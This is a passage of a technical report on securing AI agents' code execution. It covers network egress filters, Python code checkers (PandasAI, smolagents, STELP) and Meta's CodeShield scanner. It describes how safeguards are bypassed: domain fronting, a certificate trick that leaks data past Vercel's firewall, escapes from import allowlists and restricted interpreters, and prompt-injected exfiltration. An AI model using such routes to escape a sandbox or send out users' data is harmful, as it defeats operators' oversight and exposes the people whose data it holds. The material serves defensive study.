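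Vercel suggests allowing narrow hostnames whose servers don't host other sites. This avoids decryption, but a customer can't easily verify what else another company's servers host, and that may change. A more dependable option is a rule that decrypts requests to the domain and replaces the Host header's value with the approved name, so the attacker's hostname never reaches the CDN.

### AIR's certificate finding

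On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR published another way past Vercel's filter. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the attack exploits how servers handle digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. A program in the sandbox sends a specially made certificate to a server on the allowlist. When the server processes the certificate, it sends the attacker a request containing the stolen data.

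The sandbox connects only to the approved server, which passes the data on to the attacker's machine, much as the Microsoft Teams preview service did in EchoLeak. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine". Vercel's filter checks the hostname and address of the connection that leaves the sandbox, and both were permitted.

Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix it. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, and in late November its firewall documentation still mentioned neither the flaw nor a fix. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the attack, but Hoffman said the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time and he couldn't rule out earlier use.

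A customer's risk depends on the allowlist as well as the firewall, because the attack needs an approved server that reacts to the certificate in this way. A shorter allowlist gives an attacker fewer servers to try. Decrypting traffic to an approved domain would probably block the attack. The program's encrypted connection would end at the firewall, which would open its own connection to the server, so the server would not receive the program's certificate.

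In a two-week challenge that ended on September 1, Vercel (2026) had offered outsiders up to $50,000 per report for breaking the sandbox's isolation. The rules covered leaks past the firewall as well as escapes from the virtual machine. Vercel promised to publish the techniques and its fixes afterward.

### What each kind of filter can enforce

Operators can filter traffic by IP address, DNS lookup, the hostname in the TLS handshake (SNI), or the contents of a decrypted request. Each method has gaps that another can partly cover. For example, AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for running agents, combines several controls and warns that a DNS firewall doesn't stop a program from connecting directly to an IP address.

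| Filter | What it sees | What it misses | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | The address and port of each connection | Which website a program wants at a shared address; data in DNS lookups | Access to services whose addresses change |
| DNS | The names that programs look up | Connections to numeric addresses; anything sent to an allowed site | Programs that need an unlisted name or insist on their own resolver |
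| Stated hostname | The name in the SNI | Domain fronting; the contents of requests; forwarding by an approved server | Unencrypted web traffic and TLS programs that state no hostname |
| Decrypting proxy | The full web request, including its path, headers and body | Data that the program encrypted itself; what the server does with a request | Programs that reject the proxy's certificate; services that require the program's own certificate |

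Whether any traffic avoids all of these filters matters more than the order in which an operator adds them. AgentCore's sandbox mode blocked connections to outside addresses, but no rule covered DNS lookups. With only a DNS filter, code could skip the lookup and connect to an address the attacker had written into the script.

Vercel uses the first three methods together and decrypts traffic only for domains that have special rules. This blocks the direct routes, but domain fronting and AIR's attack both use a permitted name, address and connection. Blocking them requires either control over what happens inside the connection or an allowlist that excludes servers an attacker can use this way.

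### The costs of decryption

How much decryption reduces privacy depends partly on who runs the proxy. If the sandbox's vendor runs it, the added exposure is fairly small, because the vendor already runs the computer that holds the data. The exposure is larger if the traffic goes to another company's inspection service.

Tuttle suggests that customers forward requests to their own proxy, which could log requests and responses for compliance. If the proxy stored full requests, the log would contain another copy of the salary data, which might remain long after the sandbox was gone. An operator can reduce this risk by logging only each request's destination, its time and whether it was allowed, but investigators would then have less evidence after a leak.

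Decryption also changes which certificate a program checks. Normally, pip checks the package registry's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real registry. Behind a decrypting proxy, pip checks only the proxy's certificate, so the proxy has to verify the registry. If the proxy doesn't do this properly, someone could impersonate the registry without pip detecting it.

Vercel, like Cloudflare, limits the damage from a stolen signing key by creating a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, and it discards the authority when the sandbox stops. For Claude Code, Anthropic advises developers who use their own decrypting proxy to install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox. If the whole computer trusted that certificate, the developer's ordinary browsing would also be at risk.

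Some programs that reject a proxy's certificate need only extra configuration. Vercel adds its certificate to the sandbox's standard list of trusted certificates, but a program that uses its own list won't accept the certificate until the developer adds it there too. Postgres connections still work through the firewall, but Vercel doesn't apply its request-changing rules to them.

A decrypting firewall is also easy to misconfigure. In Vercel's system, a rule can select requests by path or method and then add a credential or forward them elsewhere. A request that matches no rule still goes to the allowed domain unchanged. A developer who writes a rule for one safe path may not realize that the other paths stay open unless a final rule rejects all other requests.

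Selective decryption is a reasonable compromise. An operator can decrypt traffic to a shared domain such as `github.com`, where the path and account matter, and leave traffic to single-purpose services encrypted. This is more private than decrypting everything, but for each domain left encrypted, the filter works only if the domain's servers reject mismatched hostnames and do not forward data.

A hostile script can encrypt the salaries before it puts them in a request, so even a proxy that fully decrypts the connection will find nothing when it searches for names or salary figures. A rule that permits only one account or one path still works, because the proxy can apply it without reading the salary data.

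## Data-analysis agents: screening Python code before it runs

A network filter can stop a script only when the script tries to send something. Applications that answer questions about data often try to catch harmful code earlier, by inspecting it before it runs. The simplest ones depend heavily on this check because they run the model's code on their own server, where the code can access whatever the application can.

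### From a question to a running program

Suppose the office worker's employer has a web application for exploring spreadsheets. The worker uploads `salaries.csv` and asks for the average salary. The application then takes four steps:

1. It sends the question to a language model with a description of the table.
2. The model writes a short Python program to produce the answer.
3. A checker examines the program and accepts or rejects it.
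4. The application runs an accepted program and displays the result.

Python code written by a data-analysis agent deserves no more trust than the text that led the model to write it, which may include a stranger's question or a cell in someone else's spreadsheet.

### How a checker reads five lines

Suppose the model returns this program, which ends by deleting the file because the model mistook it for a temporary copy:

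```python
import pandas as pd
import os
data = pd.read_csv("salaries.csv")
print(data.__class__, data["salary"].mean())
os.remove("salaries.csv")
```

The checker first has Python's parser turn the program into a syntax tree. The last line becomes this branch:

```
Expression
└─ Call
   ├─ function: attribute "remove"
   │            └─ of the name "os"
   └─ argument: the text "salaries.csv"
```

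An attribute is anything that a program reaches by writing a dot after an object, such as `remove` in `os.remove`. Suppose the checker has three rules. A program may import only pandas and numpy, it may call only `read_csv`, `mean` and `print`, and it may not use attributes that begin with an underscore. The checker visits every part of the tree and applies them:

| Line | What the checker finds | Decision |
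|---|---|---|
| 1 | An import of `pandas` | Accept |
| 2 | An import of `os`, which can delete files and start programs | Reject |
| 3 | A call to `read_csv` | Accept |
| 4 | Calls to `print` and `mean`, and the attribute `__class__` | Reject, because of the attribute |
| 5 | A call to `remove` | Reject |

Line 4 is a false positive, since it would only print the table's type. Checkers often forbid attributes like the one it uses anyway, because they give access to Python's internals.

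Checking the parsed tree is more precise than searching the text. A text search for `os` would also match `cost` and `position`, but the tree distinguishes a module name from a column heading or a comment. Parsing doesn't help if the list of blocked modules is incomplete. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* gives the example of a filter that blocks `os` but misses `subprocess`, another module that can start programs.

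### PandasAI: the libraries behind a permitted library

PandasAI is an open-source Python library that handles all four steps for an application. Its import allowlist once had seven modules: pandas, numpy, matplotlib, seaborn, datetime, json and base64. Developers could add others, but PandasAI warned that generated code could then use an added library without limits.

NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, showed that the seven standard modules were already too many. *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the team found the problem while reviewing one of NVIDIA's internal analytics tools. The team wrote prompts that made the model return harmful code that passed the screening.

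The weakness arises because when a Python library imports a module, that module normally becomes one of the library's attributes. A program with access to the library can then reach the module through it, with no import statement for the checker to reject. The team used such paths, along with encoded text and other ways of misleading the filters, to run commands on the machine that hosted the application.

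The CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) confirms that the product is PandasAI and identifies the flaw as CVE-2024-12366, which affected versions 2.4.3 and earlier.

The repair took several attempts. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released a first fix in July, but in November NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that bypassed it. By the time the CVE was published in February 2025, they had added a choice of security levels, a model that reviews the code, and an optional sandbox. NVIDIA thinks the model can be bypassed too, and recommends the sandbox as the main defense.

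PandasAI 3.0 went further and dropped the security levels and the option to extend the import allowlist. PandasAI tells developers in its migration guide that the sandbox now handles security, but they have to install it separately and turn it on. A security researcher using the name Eric-b (2026) reported in *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)* that the new version had also removed the syntax-tree checks. By default, it therefore ran the model's code without screening or isolation.

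This became a second CVE in March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) lists versions up to 3.0.0 as affected, while Eric-b's report concerns 3.0.0 and later, which better fits the removal of the checks in that version. According to INCIBE, the maintainers did not respond to the report. The maintainers were right to rely on isolation, but they left it off by default, so developers who kept the default settings had less protection than before.

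### Why Python is hard to screen

PandasAI's checker failed partly because its list was too generous, but three features of Python make any such checker difficult to write.

**Python decides what a name means while the program runs.** In the following program, the second line calls `len`, which counts the items in a list:

```python
count = len
print(count([52000, 61000]))
```

A rule against calls to `len` would miss it, because the tree shows a call to `count`. A checker can follow a simple assignment like this one, but it can't generally work out what a name will refer to if that depends on the data or on which branch of the program runs.

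A Python program may be able to start with a harmless value and follow links between objects to a powerful function that it never imported. Every value links to its type, and each type links to related types. A function written in Python also links to the variables of the module that defined it.

Python can look up an attribute by a name built from text, so `getattr(data, "me" + "an")` finds the same function as `data.mean`. The syntax tree for the `getattr` version contains the strings `"me"` and `"an"` but no attribute called `mean`. Python can also run a whole program assembled as text. A checker can forbid the functions that do these things, but this works only if no permitted library offers another way to do them.

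Data files can contain code. Loading a file in Python's pickle format can run instructions stored inside it. Pandas has a function that reads such files, so the program being checked could be a single harmless-looking line.

### smolagents: checking each operation as it runs

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to solve some of these problems in smolagents, its library for building agents. Agents in smolagents can write their actions as Python instead of JSON tool calls. Hugging Face argues that code is better because a program can loop, combine several tools and keep their results.

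The library includes a restricted Python interpreter. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the interpreter parses a program into a syntax tree and executes the tree's operations one at a time. It rejects any operation its developers haven't defined and any import that isn't on an allowlist, and it stops a `while` loop after a million iterations.

The interpreter runs each operation itself, so it can check actual values as well as names. Hugging Face had it inspect every value that an operation returns and block dangerous functions and modules. In the `count` example, it would resolve `count` to `len`. It can also block a program that reaches the operating-system module through `random`, which is permitted but imports that module internally.

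But when a program calls a permitted library function, ordinary Python runs that function, and the interpreter receives only the result. The interpreter must also detect every dangerous value and apply the same checks to every kind of operation.

Researchers found gaps in both its permitted functions and its checks. NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, published in July 2025, describes an escape from the interpreter in version 1.14.0. An attacker could use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host computer. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0.

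Two more records followed within eight months. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes an escape through double-underscore attributes, which the interpreter had not fully checked. Version 1.21.0 included a fix, but in March 2026 NIST's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* reported that the fix was incomplete and that a development build of version 1.25.0 was still vulnerable.

Hugging Face's *Python code executors* called the interpreter "suitable for running untrusted code" in the documentation for version 1.25.0, which came out on May 14, 2026 (Roucher, 2026, *smolagents 1.25.0*). For version 1.26.0, Hugging Face replaced the phrase with "It is not a security sandbox" and told developers to run untrusted code in a remote executor. The interpreter still restricts imports and built-in functions, but Hugging Face no longer presents those limits as a defense against hostile code.

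The new wording agrees with what Hugging Face had long said elsewhere. Its 2025 security guide already stated that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, but a developer who read only the interpreter's reference page would have gotten the opposite impression.

### Why pandas is a difficult exception

By default, smolagents allows code to import only eleven modules, mostly for mathematics, text and dates. Pandas isn't one of them, so a data-analysis agent needs an exception for the library it uses most.

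That exception allows more than calculations. In *Autonomous AI Agents*, Williams (2025), of the security company NCC Group, examined an example from Hugging Face's own online course, which more than 100,000 people had joined. The example added pandas, numpy, json and three other libraries to the list without a warning. Williams showed that a model could then use permitted libraries to read and write files on the computer, including the agent's own source code. By rewriting that code, an attacker could take over the agent the next time it started, though the attack didn't work every time.

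Pandas needs file access to read `salaries.csv`. The application needs a rule that lets the program read this one file and write no files, but an import list can't express that. An entry for pandas, like the `azure.com` entry in Codex, therefore allows far more than the job requires.

A better allowlist would permit individual operations instead of whole libraries. It might allow `groupby` and `mean`, allow `read_csv` only with the name of the uploaded file, and refuse everything else in pandas. If a new version of pandas adds a function that writes files, the allowlist blocks it by default, whereas a denylist of dangerous functions permits it until someone notices.

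The allowlist will reject many harmless programs at first, because pandas has hundreds of functions and a model may use any of several to answer the same question. Someone has to examine each function before allowing it, including what it does with unusual arguments.

### A deliberately small language

Python's flexibility need not doom the whole approach. Instead of removing dangerous features from Python, a developer can start with an empty language and add only what the work requires. The salary question could become a request such as this:

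```json
{"table": "salaries", "group_by": "department", "average": "salary"}
```

The application looks up the three fields and does the calculation with code its developers wrote. The language has no imports, no attributes and no way to turn text into code. The `table` field names an upload the application already holds, so the model can't request any other file. A malicious spreadsheet could still make the model request the wrong average, but it couldn't make the model delete the table.

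Having an agent write in a company's private language works well when people ask similar questions, but a user who wants a forecast or an unusual chart has to wait for a developer to add it. As the language grows, its interpreter gets harder to check. Models are also trained on far more Python than on any private language, which Hugging Face gives as one reason for having agents write ordinary code.

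As a compromise, Williams suggests limiting an agent's generated Python to a small subset of the language that can only do calculations, handle text, control the order of steps and call tools. If the agent needs a file or a database, a developer should write a tool for it with its own limits. For example, a `load_salaries` tool could return the salary table without letting the program open arbitrary files.

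### STELP: running programs in a safe subset

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, built a system of this kind at the bank Capital One. They based it on a transpiler, a program that translates code from one programming language into another. STELP translates Python into a more controlled version of Python:

1. It parses the program into a syntax tree.
2. It compares the tree with a configuration that lists the permitted kinds of statement, functions, modules and tools. If it finds a violation, it stops.
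3. It works through an accepted tree one statement at a time and runs an equivalent version with added controls, such as limits on loops and running time.
4. It sends calls to outside tools through a separate proxy service, with time limits and automatic retries.
5. If a program fails, a second model explains the reason to the model that wrote it, which can then try again.

Some checks happen only during the third step. In one example from the paper, a program calls two permitted tools and then tries to open a network connection. STELP runs the tool calls and blocks the program at the forbidden line. A rejected program may therefore already have changed a database, so a developer would need to undo those changes or check the whole program more strictly before running it.

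Shinde and colleagues tested STELP's safety with *HumanEval*, a set of 164 small programming problems with correct solutions. They made 470 unsafe programs by having Meta's Llama 3.3 70B add flaws to the solutions, and people reviewed the results. STELP blocked all 470 and ran 98.1% of the safe programs, so it wrongly blocked about three. Meta's CodeShield, which scans code for known flaws, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

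The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Shinde and colleagues wrote the configuration by hand to allow the minimum that the 164 safe programs needed, then adjusted it slightly. The unsafe programs were altered versions of the safe ones, so most of the additions fell outside what the configuration allowed. STELP stopped 311 of the 470 unsafe programs because they called a function that wasn't on the allowed list. Writing a configuration for one set of programs and testing it on another would be a much better guide to performance in a real product.

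The test also contained few of the dangers that defeated PandasAI and smolagents. By Shinde and colleagues' categories, 271 of the 470 programs had problems such as endless loops, files left open and mismatched data types. The other 199 ran injected code, loaded untrusted data or opened files they shouldn't. The prompt for adding flaws did not include STELP's rules, so Llama couldn't tailor the flaws to gaps in them. The test therefore doesn't measure whether STELP would resist a determined attacker.

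A data-analysis application would need a different configuration, because the test allowed eight standard modules, such as `math` and `re`, but not pandas. Adding pandas would again require deciding which of its functions are safe. The eight modules also included `random`, so STELP's other rules would have to stop code from reaching the operating system through it.

Other results are more encouraging for ordinary use:

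| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Output compared with normal Python, 361 programs | Identical in every case |
| Added running time, 262 programs | 0.19 milliseconds at the median, 520 at worst |
| Unsafe programs that the model repaired after feedback | 90.2% in fewer than two retries |

The 361 programs all fitted the configuration, so the first result shows that STELP runs permitted code correctly, not that it permits most useful code. The repairs make false positives less of a problem, since the model can often find a permitted way to do the same job, but about 8% of the programs needed more than ten retries. Detailed feedback is also risky, because a model following an attacker's instructions can use it to find out which rules remain to be tested.

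### Running any code in isolation

The alternative is to let the program use all of Python and limit what it can damage. The application sends the code and a copy of the data to a container or virtual machine, runs the program there and brings back only the answer. If the program in the example deletes `salaries.csv`, it deletes only the copy, not the worker's file.

Isolation suits data analysis especially well because most of this work doesn't need the internet. The operator can install pandas in advance and turn off the network, which avoids the difficult choice of which domains to allow. PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment* describes a container that runs entirely offline and recommends it for any application that is in production, open to the public, or used with sensitive data.

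How well the code is isolated depends on where it runs. A container shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. NVIDIA rates running code alongside the application as high risk, in a container on the same machine as medium, and on a separate machine as low.

| Approach | What hostile code can still do | Work it supports |
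|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Python with an import allowlist | Reach powerful modules through permitted libraries | Most analysis with the listed libraries |
| Restricted Python interpreter | Use permitted functions in unexpected ways, or find a missing check | Similar, but with some Python features missing |
| Small language | Misuse the operations it provides, or exploit a bug in them | Only what its developers have added |
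| Offline container | Read or alter the data inside, or attack the shared kernel | Nearly any offline Python program |
| Offline virtual machine on separate hardware | Read or alter the data inside, or attack the virtual machine software | Nearly any offline Python program |

Shinde and colleagues object that starting a container for each request adds delay and that managing its network access is complicated. Network access matters little when the network is off, and the delay depends on the product. Hugging Face lists Blaxel, for example, as a service whose virtual machines resume from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds, which a user waiting several seconds for a model's answer would not notice. The remaining difficulty is mostly in running the system. Pigment (2026), which makes business-planning software, needed a sandbox that worked both on its developers' computers and in production,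 received data from earlier steps and could handle large datasets.

NVIDIA proposes a cheaper option, running the code in the user's browser. Pyodide, a version of Python for browsers, can run many common libraries. The browser prevents web pages from reading the computer's files, and running each user's code there also keeps it away from the server and from other users. But code in a web page can normally make network requests, so the page would need a strict content security policy to stop the code from sending the salary data elsewhere.

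An operator also has to be careful about what passes between the sandbox and the application. If the sandbox returns its result as a pickle file, hostile code can hide instructions in the file that run when the application opens it. By default, Hugging Face's remote executors accept only a safer format. Credentials passed into the sandbox are also a risk. In Hugging Face's 2025 guide, a single agent's code ran in the sandbox without credentials, but a team of agents had to run entirely inside it and needed a key to call the model. Hostile code could steal that key if it found a way to send it out.

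Some programs also need to act outside the sandbox. If the worker asks the agent to correct a salary in the payroll database, the sandbox has to let that request through. The payroll tool then needs its own checks on the call's arguments, for example whether the worker is allowed to edit that record and whether the new amount is plausible.

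## Meta's CodeShield: scanning generated code for known flaws

PandasAI and smolagents screened code to stop a hostile program from taking over the computer. More often, developers scan code for honest mistakes. Code may be invalid, so that it won't run; vulnerable, so that an attacker could exploit it later; or harmful, meaning that it does something the user did not want. A program can check validity almost perfectly, but it detects vulnerabilities much less reliably, and whether code is harmful often depends on facts that aren't in the code.

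### Linting as a gate

A linter mainly checks validity. It would find a missing bracket in `average.py` before the agent wasted a step on running the script.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, built a linter into the command that their agent used to edit files. If an edit introduced a serious error, such as a syntax error, the software discarded the edit, showed the model what had gone wrong and asked it to try again. The agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo and attempted 300 bug fixes from real Python projects:

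| How the agent edited files | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Edit command with the linter | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| Ordinary shell commands | 10.3% |

The linter accounts for a difference of nine bugs, though some of that may be luck. But bad edits were common enough for a gate to matter. In a larger set of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs included at least one failed edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) extended the gate to JavaScript, again mainly to catch syntax errors.

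These scores are now out of date. Current coding agents complete far longer jobs, and they commonly run a project's own linter and tests as ordinary commands and fix whatever fails. Developers can also attach checks through hooks, and Daniel Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) covers using them to connect CodeShield to the command-line version of Codex.

### A fast pass and a slow pass

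Meta released CodeShield in 2024 with its Llama 3 models. It is now one of three scanners in LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guardrails for agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta uses the system in production.

CodeShield searches for more than 50 kinds of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the ways software goes wrong. According to Meta's *CodeShield*, it works in two passes:

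1. A fast pass looks for suspicious patterns and takes less than 100 milliseconds.
2. If the fast pass finds something, a fuller analysis follows, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average.

About 90% of inputs need only the fast pass, so the typical delay is under 70 milliseconds. The slow pass can correct false alarms, but it never examines flaws that the fast pass missed.

Some of CodeShield's rules are regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. Others use Semgrep, a scanner whose rules look like the code they are meant to find. A Semgrep rule for one common Python mistake could look like this:

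```yaml
rules:
  - id: command-through-shell
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
    message: Text from a user could add commands of its own.
    pattern: subprocess.run(..., shell=True, ...)
```

The dots in the pattern stand for any other arguments. Semgrep matches its rules against the parsed program, so line breaks and comments don't prevent a match as they might with a simple regular expression. But the rule doesn't check where the command came from, so it flags even fixed commands that no outsider can influence. It also misses dangerous calls to functions it doesn't name.

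The detector behind CodeShield has also used weggli, a pattern language for C and C++. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) shows one flaw, a call to `strcpy`, in all three notations. This C function copies text without checking that it fits in the space available.

### Where the 96% and 79% come from

Meta reports that CodeShield has 96% precision and 79% recall, meaning that 96% of the programs it flags are insecure and that it flags 79% of insecure programs.

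The figures are older than CodeShield. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, measured the Insecure Code Detector, the static analysis library that CodeShield runs. It then had 189 rules for C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. They built the test as follows:

1. They ran the detector over open-source code and collected the places where it found an insecure practice.
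2. They turned each place into a prompt. Some prompts contained the ten lines before the flaw, and others had instructions that a model wrote from the surrounding code.
3. They had models complete the prompts.
4. They labeled 50 completions per language by hand as secure or insecure, which makes 400 for eight languages, and compared the labels with the detector's verdicts.

The prompts therefore came from flaws that the detector already had rules for. If a model repeated the original mistake, the detector had a good chance of recognizing it. Flaws it had no rules for could appear only by accident, so the 79% is probably too high for code in general.

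The 96% figure depends on what counts as insecure. Bhatt and colleagues designed the detector to find risky practices rather than specific vulnerabilities. The documentation for an early release, *Shield against LLM generated insecure code*, says CodeShield flags poor coding habits as well as flaws an attacker could directly exploit, so a flag can be correct by that standard even if the program is safe in use.

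Bhatt and colleagues considered the accuracy sufficient to measure a model's overall tendency across hundreds of test cases, but blocking individual programs requires greater accuracy. Meta's later paper *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) gives the same two figures for CodeShield, which it calls "not a panacea".

In Shinde and colleagues' test of STELP, CodeShield's recall was only 68%, but many of the unsafe programs had faults that CodeShield isn't mainly designed to detect.

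### Scanners on code from newer models

Several 2026 studies tested Semgrep on model-written code, some alongside Bandit, a Python scanner. These studies cover the kind of rules CodeShield uses, but not Meta's own rule set.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran security tests on working programs from six newer models. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of Python tasks. The last three rows show its results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models it tested.

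| Programs | Judged by | Insecure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 by GPT-4o | Human reviewers | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| 888 by six newer models | Security tests | 36.5% | 59.8% | 36.7% |
| 166 web applications (BaxBench) | Working attacks | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| 347 short programs (SecEvalPlus) | Security tests | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| 211 programs for tasks that trigger scanners (RiskyPy) | A language model | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

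The last row helps to explain Meta's 79% recall. RiskyPy includes a task only if a scanner flagged a model's solution to it, which is close to how Meta chose its test cases. Recall is high on both sets but never exceeds 54% on the other four.

Precision should be compared with the share of all programs that are insecure. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged applications and 41.0% of all working ones, so a flag did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

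Firouzi and Ghafari found that a scanner can closely estimate the share of programs with flaws and still be wrong about many individual programs. Semgrep flagged 40% of their programs, nearly the true share of 39%, but only 65% of its verdicts were correct. Their reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task was designed to provoke, so some of the apparent false alarms may concern other real flaws.

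CodeQL, which traces data across functions, had higher precision in the same study (67%) but lower recall (34%). Counting only programs that both tools flagged raised precision to 76% and cut recall to 30%. GitHub, which sells CodeQL as part of its security product, now supplements it with AI detection for languages and frameworks that static rules don't cover well.

Adding more rules helped little beyond the tasks the rules were written from. Han and colleagues had a model write new Semgrep rules from examples of generated code, and these reached 98.2% precision and 99.7% recall on the 888 programs. When the rules were written from a random half of the tasks, recall was 97.0% on that half and 7.0% on the other. The new rules matched particular programs and captured almost nothing general about insecure code.

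*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) tested whether code that passes security scanners can still be exploited. Of 1,355 Python files, 654 passed both Bandit and Semgrep. A model then searched those 654 files for flaws, and an agent tried to exploit the flaws in isolated containers. The attacks fully or partly succeeded on 95 files (14.5%). The flaws that both scanners missed included weak random numbers and weakly protected passwords. Many of the files came from collections of deliberately insecure code, so the rate should be lower for ordinary code.

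### What happens with 10,000 snippets

Precision also changes with the base rate, the share of all code that is insecure. Suppose a company scans 10,000 snippets, of which either 30% or 2% are insecure. Bhatt and colleagues reported an average of 30% for the older models they tested. The 2% comes from Meta's early documentation, in which over 98% of production traffic counted as benign. Both rates rely on Meta's own detector, so the true rates may differ.

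The calculation makes these assumptions:

- Each snippet is either secure or insecure, and the scanner gives it one verdict.
- The scanner catches the same share of insecure snippets at both base rates, and wrongly flags the same share of secure ones.
- Meta's 96% and 79% apply when 30% of the code is insecure.
- Semgrep's official rules perform as they did for Han and colleagues, whose percentages correspond to catching 119 of 324 insecure programs and flagging 80 of 564 secure ones.

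By Meta's figures, the scanner would catch 79% of 3,000 insecure snippets, or 2,370. If these are 96% of all alarms, there are about 2,469 alarms, of which 99 are false, so the scanner wrongly flags 1.41% of the 7,000 secure snippets. At the lower base rate, with 200 insecure snippets and 9,800 secure ones, it catches 200 × 0.79 = 158 insecure snippets and wrongly flags 1.41% of the secure ones, or 138.

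| Scanner and base rate | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's figures, 30% insecure | 2,370 | 630 | 99 | 96% |
| Meta's figures, 2% insecure | 158 | 42 | 138 | 53% |
| Semgrep's official rules, 30% insecure | 1,102 | 1,898 | 993 | 53% |
| Semgrep's official rules, 2% insecure | 73 | 127 | 1,390 | 5% |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of secure code that the scanner flags:

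precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When insecure code becomes rare, the scanner has fewer flaws to miss but raises slightly more false alarms, because there is more secure code to flag. Even with Meta's figures, almost half of the alarms are then false, and with Semgrep's official rules 19 out of 20 are. A team that blocked every flagged snippet would therefore block a lot of secure code. It could more reasonably have flagged code checked again, which an agent can do more cheaply than a person.

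### When the model obeys the scanner

LlamaFirewall can send alarms back to the agent. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an agent that copies a popular but unsafe database query from the web. The query inserts a user's text directly, so an attacker could add commands to it. CodeShield rejects the code, and the agent revises it until the scan is clean.

Lunghi and colleagues tested a closely related method. Their software ran Semgrep after each line of code, removed any flagged line and everything after it, and added the warning to the prompt before the model continued. This is SWE-agent's gate with a security scanner instead of a linter. On RiskyPy, the share of DeepSeek's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticize and revise its own code without a scanner reached 63.5%, but used about ten times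 as many tokens. Neither of the two older Qwen models improved significantly.

The method can also break working code. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from other machines, and a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The models had instructions to put the task ahead of the scanner's advice, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. Fewer attacks then succeeded, partly because other machines could no longer reach the applications.

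A clean scan is therefore poor evidence that the revised code is secure. In all 12 of Lunghi and colleagues' comparisons on RiskyPy, scanner feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without alarms. Under the separate security judge, the improvement was significant in only two. Anyone using such a loop should test the revised code with something other than the scanner that guided it, and turn off rules that conflict with the task.

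Feedback also can't help when the scanner finds nothing. Han and colleagues gave a model tasks on which it had previously written insecure code, and inserted warnings while it was still reasoning. With Semgrep's official rules, the share of secure, working programs from one Qwen model rose from 12.6% to 27.7%. Of the 222 insecure programs that remained, 180 had never triggered a warning.

### Scanning code inside a tool call

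In Meta's database example, CodeShield checks code before it becomes part of a product, while Invariant Labs' *Code Validation* describes how to check code before an agent runs it. A developer writes a rule for a particular tool, such as one that runs Python. When the model calls the tool, the rule passes the code in the call's arguments to Semgrep. If Semgrep reports any problem, the rule raises an error before the code runs.

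The same system can parse Python and list its imports and function calls, or just report a syntax error, so one rule language covers both linting and security scanning. Invariant Labs' sample rule reacts to every Semgrep finding, which would cause many false alarms when real flaws are rare. Each finding has a severity, so a developer could block only the serious ones.

The rule also has to match how the agent writes code. In the salary job, the agent creates `average.py` with a shell command, so the Python is text inside a `bash` call. A rule for the Python tool wouldn't apply, and scanning the call as shell code wouldn't analyze the Python. The next call contains only the script's name. To cover this job, the developer would have to extract the script from the shell command or scan the file just before it runs.

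### Vulnerable code and harmful code

A vulnerable program gives an attacker an opening, usually by accident. A harmful program may contain no such flaw. Suppose the office worker asks for a script that sends the salary file to the company's payroll provider:

```python
import requests
with open("salaries.csv", "rb") as file:
    requests.post("https://payroll.example/upload", data=file)
```

If a prompt injection led the model to write a stranger's address instead, the script would steal data, but its syntax tree would differ only in one string. Reading a file and sending a request are both ordinary operations. The second script is harmful because the worker didn't ask for it and the address belongs to someone else, and neither fact is in the code.

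| Program | Valid | Vulnerable | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| `average.py` with a missing bracket | No | No, since it can't run | No |
| A requested web page that puts visitors' text directly into database queries | Yes | Yes | No |
| A script that uploads salaries to the payroll provider, as requested | Yes | No | No |
| The same script with a stranger's address | Yes | No | Yes |

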